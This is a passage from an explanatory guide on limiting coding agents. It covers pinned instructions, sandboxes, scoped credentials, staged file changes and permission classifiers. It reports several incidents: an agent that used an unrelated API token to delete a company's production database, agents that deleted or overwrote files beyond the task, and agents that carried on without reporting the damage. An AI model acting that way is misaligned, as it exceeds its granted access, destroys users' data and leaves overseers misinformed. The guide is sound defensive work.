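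### Keeping an instruction in force

The simplest remedy is to pin the instruction by keeping it outside the history that the harness compacts and adding it back word for word each time. In Chen's tests, this took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. Rules also survived in the system message, which holds the maker's or operator's standing instructions, but the same rules in an ordinary user message did not. Developers should therefore check whether their harness reloads the context file after compaction and, if it does, put lasting rules there.

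The workflow still needs a way to identify which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues used a small model that reads only the user's messages and keeps a separate list of constraints. The list retained more than 90 percent of the constraints, but the model would miss a rule that the agent had read in a file. Chen's method is also limited, because it works only for rules that someone can quote.

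The agent may see a pinned instruction and still not follow it, as with rules in a context file. When Wang and colleagues repeated the ban on deletions right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. If a violation would do serious damage, something outside the model has to prevent it. The company could withhold the staging database's password for the day, so that the agent couldn't log in even if the summary left out the instruction.

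### Signs of a degraded session, and restarting from a specification

Sometimes the history contains so many corrections that pinning one more sentence won't help. Jarmak lists several signs, which in the invoice run might look like this:

- The agent again proposes changing the ledger, although the developer has already rejected that.
- It continues to edit files it chose under an earlier plan.
- It explains a new test failure with an assumption that the developer has corrected.
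- It spends several rounds trying to reconcile summaries that disagree.

Repeated identical calls are another warning sign. Fan and colleagues' harness reminds the model to try something else after five identical calls. Session length alone is a poor guide, because a short session can go wrong after one misunderstanding while a long one stays on course.

Jarmak's remedy is to start a new session from a written specification. This differs from a cold restart, which keeps nothing. She separates what the developer has decided from what has happened so far, and adds a starting instruction. For the invoices, the text might read:

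> **Specification (replaces all earlier instructions):** Round tax once, on the sum of the lines. The ledger is right, so don't change it. Leave the staging database alone today. We haven't decided whether to correct invoices we have already sent. **State:** The current diff changes billing/invoice.py. Both new tests pass. Four older invoice tests fail, and their output is in failures.txt. **Next step:** Find out whether those four tests expect the old totals. Don't edit the tests.

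This takes a few hundred tokens, so the new session starts with under 7,000 tokens instead of the old one's 62,000. The developer should write the "State" part from the diff and test output, because a summary by the old session's agent may repeat its mistake.

The evidence for restarting is indirect. Jarmak cites Laban and colleagues (2025), who simulated more than 200,000 conversations and found that performance fell by an average of 39 percent when instructions arrived over several turns instead of all at once. Models made an early assumption and often failed to recover when later messages contradicted it. Those conversations didn't involve tools, whereas a coding agent can also learn from a failing test that its assumption was wrong. Restarting clears the context, but that doesn't establish that a fresh attempt succeeds more often.

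After a restart, the new agent may repeat searches, and it has no record of the ideas the old one tried and dropped unless somebody writes them down. A specification can also make a provisional choice look final, so the example lists the invoices already sent as undecided.

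## Limiting what the agent can reach and damage

Limits enforced outside the model apply even when the agent loses or ignores an instruction. They matter most where nobody can undo the damage, which in the invoice example means the staging database and the cloud account whose credential sits in an old deployment script.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its data with Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page.

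Jer Crane, the founder, described the deletion in a long post on X, which Financial Express and Techzine reported. His account runs as follows:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found that a credential didn't match.
2. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of storage. It assumed that the deletion would affect only staging.
3. It looked for an API token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains.
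4. It sent Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the production database, and Railway deleted it without asking for confirmation. The whole thing took nine seconds.
5. The backups stored with the volume disappeared too. The newest restore point Crane could find was months old.

In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The token had account scope, the broadest that Railway offers, and he concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the choice of scope obvious. He also confirms that deletions through the API took effect immediately, while those made in the web dashboard could be undone for 48 hours.

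Crane thought the backups were gone, but Abdelwahab writes that the request made them look unavailable in the interface, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters. He doesn't say which copy Railway used, but the company recovered all the data, and Financial Express reports that Crane later confirmed the recovery. Techzine's statement that months of data could not be fully recovered is therefore out of date. The outage still lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

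Crane is the source for what the agent was doing beforehand and why it chose to delete something. Railway could see the request but presumably not the conversation that led to it. Many reports quote the agent's "confession", in which it admits to guessing and to breaking its rules. The agent wrote this after the deletion, when Crane asked for an explanation, so it isn't a record of how the agent reached the decision. The rule it quoted covers destructive commands in git, the program that keeps a repository's history, and doesn't mention storage volumes.

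Several boundaries could have stopped this chain. If Crane had kept the token where the agent couldn't read it, the agent would have had nothing to send at step 4. If the token had been limited to staging, Railway would have refused the request. Railway offers tokens for a single project and environment, but as Abdelwahab describes them, they limit where a token works and not what it can do there. So a token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete the live database.

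A delay before deletion would have helped even with the wrong token. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway has since given API deletions the same 48-hour window as the dashboard and also delays the deletion of backups. It also reported that Railway recovered the data, which the customer could no longer see, as the hosting company did after the DataTalks.Club deletion. A company that relies on such a recovery is trusting a copy that it has never checked and can't restore by itself.

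### A study of 290 reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), presented at the operating systems conference SOSP, examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent run without approval prompts.) The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, so they don't include PocketOS.

The reports came from GitHub issues (205), social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and a United States government database of software vulnerabilities (11). They covered 13 harnesses. Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

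They then sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrations of an attack and 83 weaknesses without demonstrated harm. They analyzed 100 reports by hand to define categories for causes and effects. An agent then labeled all 290. They compared its labels with their own on the first 100 and reviewed the rest, but don't report how often the two sets of labels agreed.

The table shows the causes by role. One report can have several causes, so the three totals add up to 491.

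| Role | Reports | Causes within the role |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | 218 | Guardrails that failed (147); fixed policies that didn't suit the task (130) |
| Model | 168 | Actions that didn't match the user's intent (130); instructions not followed (56); instructions planted by an attacker (21) |
| User | 105 | Automatic approval of every action (80); approval prompts that didn't reveal the effect (31) |

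Some of the model's errors were small slips. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home folder instead, because "~" is also the shell's shorthand for that folder. In 28 reports, the agent broke an instruction that had dropped out of its context, which pinning is meant to prevent.

Zhong and colleagues examined the effects of the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks. Overwriting files was the most common kind of harm (44 percent), followed by deleting them (39 percent) and leaking secrets (17 percent). In 42 percent of cases, the harm reached beyond the project folder. In 68 percent of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as though nothing had happened, so its final report is a poor way to find out about damage.

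Among cases with known recoverability, 40 percent could not be fully recovered. Data was lost completely in 23 percent and partly in 17 percent, for example when the user hadn't yet committed recent work to git. Another 29 percent took considerable effort to repair, and 31 percent were easy to repair. Some harm can't be undone. Once an attacker has a leaked password, for example, the owner can only revoke it.

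These figures don't give an incident rate, because nobody knows how many sessions the 290 reports came from. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and GitHub Copilot in 28, but that could reflect how many people use each tool or where they complain. People also have more reason to write about a lost drive than about a file they quickly restored, so 40 percent probably overstates how often accidents are permanent. Leaks that victims never notice have the opposite effect, because they go unreported.

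The high count for harnesses may also partly reflect the sources, since someone who opens a GitHub issue is often asking the maker of a harness to fix it. The study is stronger evidence about how the damage happens, because similar failures recur across products from different makers.

### Six kinds of boundary

The boundaries differ in who or what enforces them, and in how much ordinary work they get in the way of.

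| Boundary | What it enforces | What it leaves open | What work it obstructs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Nothing, though the model usually complies | Any action, if the model ignores or loses the instruction | Very little |
| Rules on built-in tools | The harness refuses to read or edit certain files | The same files through shell commands, unless the rule covers those too | Legitimate edits to the protected files |
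| Filters on command text | The harness blocks commands that match a pattern, or asks first | Effects that the text doesn't reveal | Harmless commands that match the pattern |
| Sandbox | The operating system blocks files and network addresses outside a set limit | Everything inside the limit | Builds, tests and tools that need something outside it |
| Narrowly scoped credentials | The remote service refuses requests beyond the credential's scope | Damage within that scope | Tasks that need wider access, until somebody grants it |
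| Staged changes | The real files stay as they were until a person accepts the changes | Leaked secrets and changes to remote systems | Other people's use of the result, until somebody reviews it |

Written instructions are still useful because they can convey a purpose that a technical rule can't. But as Jarmak puts it, a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of the agent's capabilities.

Shell commands can bypass rules on built-in tools. The harness itself carries out a built-in "read file" action and can reliably refuse it, but a shell command starts a separate program that may open the same file. The University of Vermont warns in its guidance on Claude Code that a control on one path doesn't automatically cover the other. This gap contributed to 77 of the 290 reports.

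Filters are meant to close the gap by examining the text of each shell command. Five of the six harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compared came with ready-made rules, from 10 in OpenCode to about 150 in Claude Code. Filtering is difficult because different commands can have the same effect, and a single command can do many things. For instance, an ordinary build command may run a script from an outside package that nobody on the project has read. A filter can catch a familiar mistake, such as a careless delete command, but it isn't a dependable barrier.

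A sandbox restricts the running program, however the agent worded the command. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that it needs limits on both files and network. Without a network limit, a program can send a secret it has read to someone else. If only the network is limited, the program can tamper with the system to get network access.

Sandboxes also block legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found complaints about test suites, builds and access to graphics processors, and Anthropic notes that Docker, a widely used program for running software in containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Users may turn off a limit that gets in their way too often. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

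Narrow credentials are the main protection for anything outside the computer, because the remote service rejects any action they don't permit. The agent doesn't need to hold the real credential. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, a separate program keeps the user's GitHub token outside the sandbox and issues limited credentials for use inside it, according to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*. Codex's cloud version supplies secrets during setup and removes them before the agent starts, as OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes.

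### Staged changes and YoloFS

Version control lets a developer undo many edits, but Git doesn't track files outside the repository or files it is configured to ignore, which often contain settings and passwords. It also stores its history in an ordinary folder that the agent may be able to delete.

Zhong and colleagues built a system called YoloFS to cover these gaps on Linux. It sits between the agent's commands and the real files and works as follows:

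1. Each path has a rule, such as "allow", "read-only", "ask" or "deny". If a command touches a path marked "ask", YoloFS pauses it and asks the developer about that particular file.
2. Any change goes into a separate store. The agent sees the changed file, but the original stays as it was.
3. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and gives the agent a list of files that the command created, changed or deleted.
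4. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach.
5. At the end, the developer reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes or alter the rules.

The "ask" and "deny" rules are needed because a snapshot can restore a deleted file but can't undo the reading of a password.

In the first test, Claude Code had to run routine commands with hidden destructive effects in 11 tasks, each in a project of 10 to 41 lines. The destructive code was in a readable script in three tasks, behind layers of scripts in five, and in compiled programs without source code in three. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and undid the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks. In one of these, a code formatter also deleted two documentation files. The agent saw the deletions in the list, went back to the snapshot, and then read the script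 to find out what had happened.

In the other three tasks the agent accepted the damage as normal. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and deleted the original. The agent noticed but thought this was how the deployment worked. The real files were still safe because the changes were only staged, but they would stay safe only if the developer spotted the problem.

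Without YoloFS, Claude Code with the same model let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. Codex asked the user in all 11, because its sandbox blocked the command and it needed permission to run it outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues don't count this as success, since the prompt showed only an innocent-looking command. That is fair, although the three remaining cases with YoloFS also depend on a person making the right decision. In those cases, however, the developer would see a list of deleted files. No real developers took part, so the test doesn't show how often they would read the list carefully.

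The second test measured interruptions during ordinary work. It had 112 tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file, inside or outside the project folder. A test program answered every permission prompt with "allow" and, where possible, "don't ask again".

| | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
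| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

Across 100 such tasks, YoloFS would save a Claude Code user about 50 interruptions. It does no better than Codex on this measure, but it adds the ability to inspect and undo what a command did. In a test that involved building the Linux kernel, it was as fast as the ordinary file system except for 3.5 extra seconds to accept changes to more than 100,000 files.

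YoloFS is a research system that covers only files, so it couldn't have undone the PocketOS deletion, which happened on Railway's servers. A rule against reading the file that held the token might have prevented the deletion, but someone would have had to know the token was there.

### What Claude Code and Codex restrict by default

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026, but Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permission mode, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox* from June 2026. The table compares the two products on the developer's own computer, with Claude Code's sandbox switched on.

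| | Claude Code, sandbox on | Codex, default mode |
|---|---|---|
| Where commands can write | The project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer adds | The workspace, which includes temporary folders, but not its .git folder |
| Network | Asks the first time a command needs a new domain | Off, and asks when a command needs it |
| When the sandbox blocks a command | May retry outside it, depending on the permission settings | Asks before running it outside |

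Sandboxing is weakest at limiting what the agent can read. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warned in June that by default a sandboxed command can read almost the whole computer, including the files where cloud and login credentials are usually stored. The developer has to block those files separately. Codex also lets developers make chosen files unreadable while leaving the rest of the workspace writable.

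Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. The built-in file tools follow permission rules instead, and some add-ons run with the developer's full access. If the developer blocks a secrets file only in the sandbox settings, the built-in file tools can still read it. A "deny" entry in the permission rules blocks both those tools and shell commands, because Claude Code adds those entries to the sandbox's own limits.

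Two more defaults can weaken the sandbox without the developer noticing. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox, although one setting prevents it from starting in that case. A rule that approves a command in advance also approves retrying it outside the sandbox, unless strict sandbox mode is on. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside WSL2, the system for running Linux programs on Windows.

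Anthropic says the shell sandbox isn't enough on its own for unattended work without approval prompts. It recommends running the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), or a separate tool that wraps the entire program. OpenAI's published configuration for its own staff permits only Codex's two sandboxed modes. OpenAI also allows connections to expected addresses and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

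Sandbox defaults vary just as much among other products. Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses and found that Codex and Cursor had the sandbox on by default but could fall back to running without it. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot kept it off unless the user turned it on, and OpenCode had no sandbox.

### Setting limits for the invoice fix

The billing company can set its limits in this order, before the agent starts.

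1. **List what the task needs.** The agent has to read the code, edit the invoice calculation and its tests, and run the test suite. It doesn't need the staging database or the cloud account. If the required packages are already installed, it doesn't need the internet either.
2. **Remove credentials it doesn't need.** Deleting the line from the old deployment script isn't enough, because the repository's history still contains it. The company revokes the credential. If something still uses it, the company issues a narrower one and stores it outside the project.
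3. **Separate staging from production.** The two databases get different passwords, and neither password is available to the agent. If a later task needs realistic data, the developer can create a local database with 50 invented invoices, which costs nothing to lose. This also protects customers' details, since Anthropic notes that whatever Claude Code reads goes to the model's provider, with or without a sandbox.
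4. **Restrict files and network.** The developer turns on the sandbox and blocks network access. A permission rule makes the ledger module and its test file read-only, which leaves 398 of the 400 files writable. The developer could instead allow edits to only two files, but the agent might then have to stop whenever it needed to change a shared helper. Since git can restore the other files, the looser limit is reasonable here.
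5. **Keep backups out of the agent's reach.** The developer pushes the current code to a server that the agent can't write to. The company keeps its database backups in a separate account, so that no credential on the developer's computer can delete both the database and the backups.
6. **Test the limits.** The developer has the agent try actions that should work and actions that should fail.

How often to make a backup depends on how much work the company is willing to redo. Suppose it issues 25 invoices an hour from 8 a.m. and backs up its live database at 2 a.m. If somebody deletes the database at 4 p.m., the company has to re-enter 200 invoices. With hourly backups, it would have to re-enter at most 25. This step includes a trial restore, because nobody knows whether a backup works until somebody has restored it.

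For step 6, Jarmak checks a boundary in both directions and accepts a configuration only if every check passes. The company's list might be:

| The agent tries to | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Edit billing/invoice.py | Works |
| Run all 1,200 tests | Finishes in about six minutes |
| Edit billing/ledger.py, with the file tool and through the shell | Blocked both times |
| Read a decoy password file, with the file tool and through the shell | Blocked both times |
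| Create a file in the developer's home folder | Blocked |
| Connect to the staging database | Blocked |

The password file should be a decoy because, if the block fails, the agent will send the file's contents to the model's provider. The developer also has to check that the error comes from the harness, the operating system or the database server. If the model doesn't attempt the blocked action, the test shows only that it followed an instruction this time.

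In Claude Code, the agent has to run these commands itself, because commands the developer types into the session usually run outside the sandbox. If the agent asks to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, the developer declines. Codex has a separate command for testing its sandbox without involving the model. The checks are worth repeating after each update.

The first run may well show that a limit is too tight. Suppose 30 of the 1,200 tests fail because they write to a log folder outside the project. The better fix is to add that folder to the list of writable places and run the tests again, which takes another six minutes. Turning the sandbox off is quicker, but it would also remove the limit on the network.

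## Deciding which actions need approval, and whose

With these limits in place, the agent can't reach the staging database or the cloud account. It can still do things the developer wouldn't want, such as discarding an afternoon of uncommitted work. Some tasks also need a limit briefly relaxed, for example to download a package. Someone therefore has to choose how such actions are approved or refused, and there are four common ways.

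- Ask a person each time. The harness stops before each action that could change something and shows an approval prompt.
- Allow a class of actions by rule. The developer decides once, for instance that the agent may always run the test suite, and the harness applies the rule without asking.
- Let a classifier decide. A second model judges each action as it comes up and either lets it through or blocks it.
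- Ask only at milestones. The agent works without interruption up to an agreed point, such as a finished plan, and then waits for a person to confirm.

A project can mix these, and most should, because the actions in even a small task differ so much.

### Sorting the actions of the invoice fix

Whether an action needs approval, and whose, depends mostly on whether the company can undo it and whom it affects. The table sorts the actions that might come up during or after the invoice fix.

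| Action | Can the company undo it? | Whom it affects | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and read project files | Nothing to undo, but the text goes to the model's provider | The company | A rule allows it, except for blocked files |
| Edit the invoice code, run the tests | Yes, with git | The developer | A rule allows it |
| Delete files that git doesn't track | Only from a copy | The developer | The classifier |
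| Download a package the project doesn't use yet | Partly, since its code may already have run | Everyone who works on the program | The developer |
| Push a branch and open a pull request | Mostly, though colleagues may have seen it | Colleagues | The classifier |
| Merge the change | Yes, but not the invoices sent in the meantime | Customers | A colleague, after review |
| Change totals in the staging database | Only from a copy | The colleague testing on it | That colleague |
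| Correct invoices already sent | No | Customers and accounts | The accounts department |

How alarming a command looks is a poor guide to whether it needs approval. Deleting a source file sounds drastic, but git restores it in a second. Merging is routine, but if a bad merge goes live at 9 a.m. and nobody notices until 4 p.m., it can affect 175 invoices at a rate of 25 an hour.

The last column matters because an approval prompt normally goes to whoever started the agent. The developer can judge a change to the code, but can only guess whether a colleague is halfway through a test or whether the accounts team would rather accept a one-cent error than reissue an invoice.

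Practitioners seem to sort requests in much the same way. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 98.1 percent were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, 69.2 percent were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 56.1 percent would never give it administrator rights. Two thirds were less willing to grant a request that didn't fit the task.

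### How carefully people read approval prompts

Such preferences help only if people look at the request. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approve seven types of action without close review. The types included running destructive commands and reading passwords or other secrets.

The researchers recruited participants in August and September 2026, first through social media and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and then through Prolific, a platform for paid study participants. They received 583 submissions and kept 203. The largest group they removed was 251 responses completed in under 13 minutes, which they considered too fast to be careful. The sample isn't representative of developers. Nearly two thirds lived in the United States, and people who volunteer for a survey on agents may be unusually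 interested in them.

Overall, 64 percent of the developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 percent among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 percent among the other 97. That difference isn't statistically significant, and the data fit anything from a considerable advantage for careful code reviewers to a small disadvantage (95 percent interval for the odds ratio, 0.41 to 1.42). Careful code review therefore doesn't guarantee careful approval, but the two may still be related. Developers who inspected diffs, for instance, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review.

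Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents weren't more careful either. Seventy percent of them often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of the rest. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

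These answers are self-reported, and developers may misremember or prefer not to admit carelessness. The headline figure counts anyone who answered "often" for at least one of the seven types of action, so it is much higher than the figure for any one type, which ranged from 21 percent for secrets to 36 percent for internet access and connected tools. Approving a familiar test command at a glance is sensible, but the survey can distinguish that from approving a deletion at a glance only by the broad type of action.

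In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully and 33.6 percent said they skim them. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after noticing that the requests all looked alike. This is approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests after seeing enough harmless ones.

Usage data are consistent with that account but don't prove it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, but a perfectly attentive user would do the same if 97 percent of the requests were harmless.

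By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had created a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python or Node program, which in practice lets it do almost anything. Narrower rules are safer. A rule that only allows the agent to run the billing tests, for example, approves one action and leaves the user to decide on others.

### What a permission classifier judges

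Claude Code's auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains how the harness divides up the agent's actions:

1. Reading and searching go ahead, and so does anything that a narrow rule allows. In this mode the harness ignores rules broad enough to permit any program.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead too, because the developer can review and undo them with version control.
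3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

The classifier assesses what an action would actually do and whether the user authorized it. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. A general goal doesn't count as permission for every step toward it. If a user says "clean up old branches", the classifier should still block a mass deletion of branches on the shared server, because the user may have meant only the local ones.

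Claude Code has more than twenty rules for what to block, covering irreversible deletion, sending data to outside services, weakening security settings, searching for credentials that nobody offered, and skipping review on shared systems. A quick first check leans toward blocking, and a slower second check re-examines the actions it flags. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person.

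The classifier doesn't judge whether the work is correct. When the agent changed the ledger to match the faulty invoices, it edited files inside the project, and auto mode would have allowed those edits at the second step without checking them.

Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of actions. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless calls in a set of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. It also missed 17 percent of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted while trying to help.

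Seventeen percent of 52 cases is about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. A developer can make that mistake less likely by stating plainly what the agent may not do.

The quick check alone would have missed only 6.6 percent of the overeager actions, but it also blocked 8.5 percent of harmless calls. That is about five unnecessary blocks in a run of 60 calls, compared with about one in every four such runs when both checks are used. Anthropic gave up some safety for fewer interruptions, which is reasonable for everyday work but a worse choice for a live database.

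### The test with 1,053 paid testers

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Its main evidence was an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the prompt's text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

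The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5 percent, well below their overall rate. At least in this test, adding an ordinary prompt after the classifier would have increased the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943.

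Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it sells Claude Code and promotes auto mode partly for letting the agent run longer without stopping. It also reports that business customers who use the mode produce about 25 percent more pull requests. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how hard they were to spot.

The setting was also artificial. Nothing the testers owned was at risk, which probably made them less careful than they would be with their own files, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. I suspect the first effect is larger and that 13.6 percent is too low for developers on their own projects, but low stakes alone would not easily explain the decline over a session.

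Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. The stakes in these sessions were real, but users had chosen their own mode. They may well have picked manual approval for riskier work, such as work on a production system, and that alone could produce a gap.

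### Ten dangerous actions

Suppose the billing company's agents propose ten dangerous actions over a year. If its developers performed like the testers, about 8.6 would go through. With the classifier, about 1.1 would go through, or 1.7 at the March miss rate of 17 percent.

Two other experiments suggest that people can do much better than the testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6 percent of these overreaches.

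In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each about office tasks. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. Volunteers approved 55 percent of these forbidden requests with a conventional prompt, and 24.2 percent when the prompt also described the consequences.

The table applies each rate to ten unwanted actions.

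| Who decided | What they were judging | How many of ten pass |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers (Anthropic) | One dangerous command per coding session | 8.6 |
| Classifier (Anthropic, August) | The same commands | 1.1 |
| Classifier (Anthropic, March) | 52 real overeager actions | 1.7 |
| People asked every time (Yan) | 7 unrequested actions among 18 | 4.0 |
| People with a conventional prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | 6 forbidden requests among 12 | 5.5 |
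| People shown the consequences (Hossain and colleagues) | The same kinds of request | 2.4 |

None of these numbers predicts what would happen at the billing company. People in the last two experiments met an unwanted request every second or third time, which keeps people alert, but a developer may see hundreds of harmless prompts before a bad one. The actions differ too. Most of Yan's participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would call helpful.

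The classifier's rates also have problems. The August commands were clearly dangerous, and they may have had little to do with the task because the prompts that showed them replaced ordinary ones. An overeager action is usually related to the task, which makes it harder to recognize. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since March, so the current rate may be higher or lower than 17 percent. And in a count of ten, losing a scratch file counts the same as losing a customer database.

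### The case for asking a person about rare, consequential actions

That last point is the best reason to keep people involved. Letting through one dangerous action in ten is tolerable when git or a backup can repair the damage, but not when the action deletes the live database. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to review such changes themselves.

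People also know things that no classifier can learn from the session, such as whether the colleague has finished testing, and they have time to make a few good decisions. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33.2 seconds with one that spelled out the consequences. At those speeds, a run with 40 prompts would take about 11 or 22 minutes of a person's time, while three of the more detailed prompts would take under two minutes.

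Showing people fewer prompts does not seem to make them read each one more carefully. Even early in a session, before much fatigue could set in, Anthropic's testers missed 83 percent of the dangerous commands. In Yan's experiment, one group wrote standing rules that set each kind of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but this group approved 66.8 percent of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3 percent among people who saw every action. The two groups didn't see quite the same requests, so this isn't a clean comparison.

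The content of the approval prompt seems to matter more. Hossain and colleagues describe an agent that asks to send a file named report.csv to an approved auditor. The user had said to send only totals, but the agent had built the file from raw invoice rows several steps earlier. If the prompt shows only the next step, the request looks fine.

One study tested four versions of the approval prompt. Adding the exact details of the action lowered the approval rate for forbidden requests from 55 to 43.3 percent, and adding the user's original restriction and a full log lowered it to 32.5 percent. Replacing the log with the same facts arranged around the consequence lowered it to 24.2 percent, but this last drop may be due to chance. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7 percent with the plainest prompt to 85.8 percent with the fullest. The study was exploratory and didn't involve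 coding, so the figures are only a rough guide.

For the billing company, suppose accounts decides that the old invoices need correcting after all, and the agent has prepared a script. A useful request to accounts, made at 2 p.m., might read:

> This script changes the totals of 340 invoices in the live database by one cent each. Customers have already paid 212 of them. It sends no emails. The last backup is from 2 a.m. If we restore it, we have to re-enter the 150 invoices issued since 8 a.m.

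The prompt "Run fix_totals.py?" would describe the same action, but the longer version lets someone in accounts see that it would be wiser to make a fresh backup first or wait until evening. A person, rather than the agent, can then run the script, as Alexey Grigorev now does with destructive commands, so that approval takes more than a click.

### Milestones and interruptions

Approval prompts cover single actions, but a series of harmless actions can still lead to the wrong result. A check-in at a milestone lets the developer judge whether the work is heading in the right direction. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy et al., 2025) compared check-ins during a task with a single confirmation at the end. Its 48 participants supervised agents in three kinds of task and corrected the agents' mistakes. Intermediate check-ins reduced task time by 13.54 percent, and 39 participants preferred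 them. The study used general computer tasks and did not measure whether check-ins prevented damage.

Checking earlier saves time because it leaves less work to redo. Suppose the invoice fix takes the agent 20 minutes, and in one run out of five it picks the wrong module. If the developer looks only at the end, the company loses an average of 4 minutes per run. If the agent presents its plan after 5 minutes and the developer takes one minute to read it, the company loses an average of 2 minutes, one for reading and one for the fifth of runs in which the first 5 minutes are wasted. This assumes that the developer spots the mistake in the plan, which is easy if the plan says "I will change the ledger to match the invoices" and the developer knows that the ledger is right.

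Developers seem to like this arrangement. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 mostly very experienced users of coding agents. Of these, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, while two wanted them only for risky or unexpected events. In the larger survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent wanted the agent to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent when its instructions were ambiguous.

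People also appear to take plans more seriously than permission prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they see, but only 3 percent of permission requests. This suggests that users read the plans. It doesn't show that they catch more dangers this way, because a developer may reject a plan just because another approach is neater.

For the invoice fix, two milestones would be enough, one when the agent has a plan and one before it opens the pull request. Neither would stop a destructive command in between, so the rules and the classifier still have to cover individual actions.

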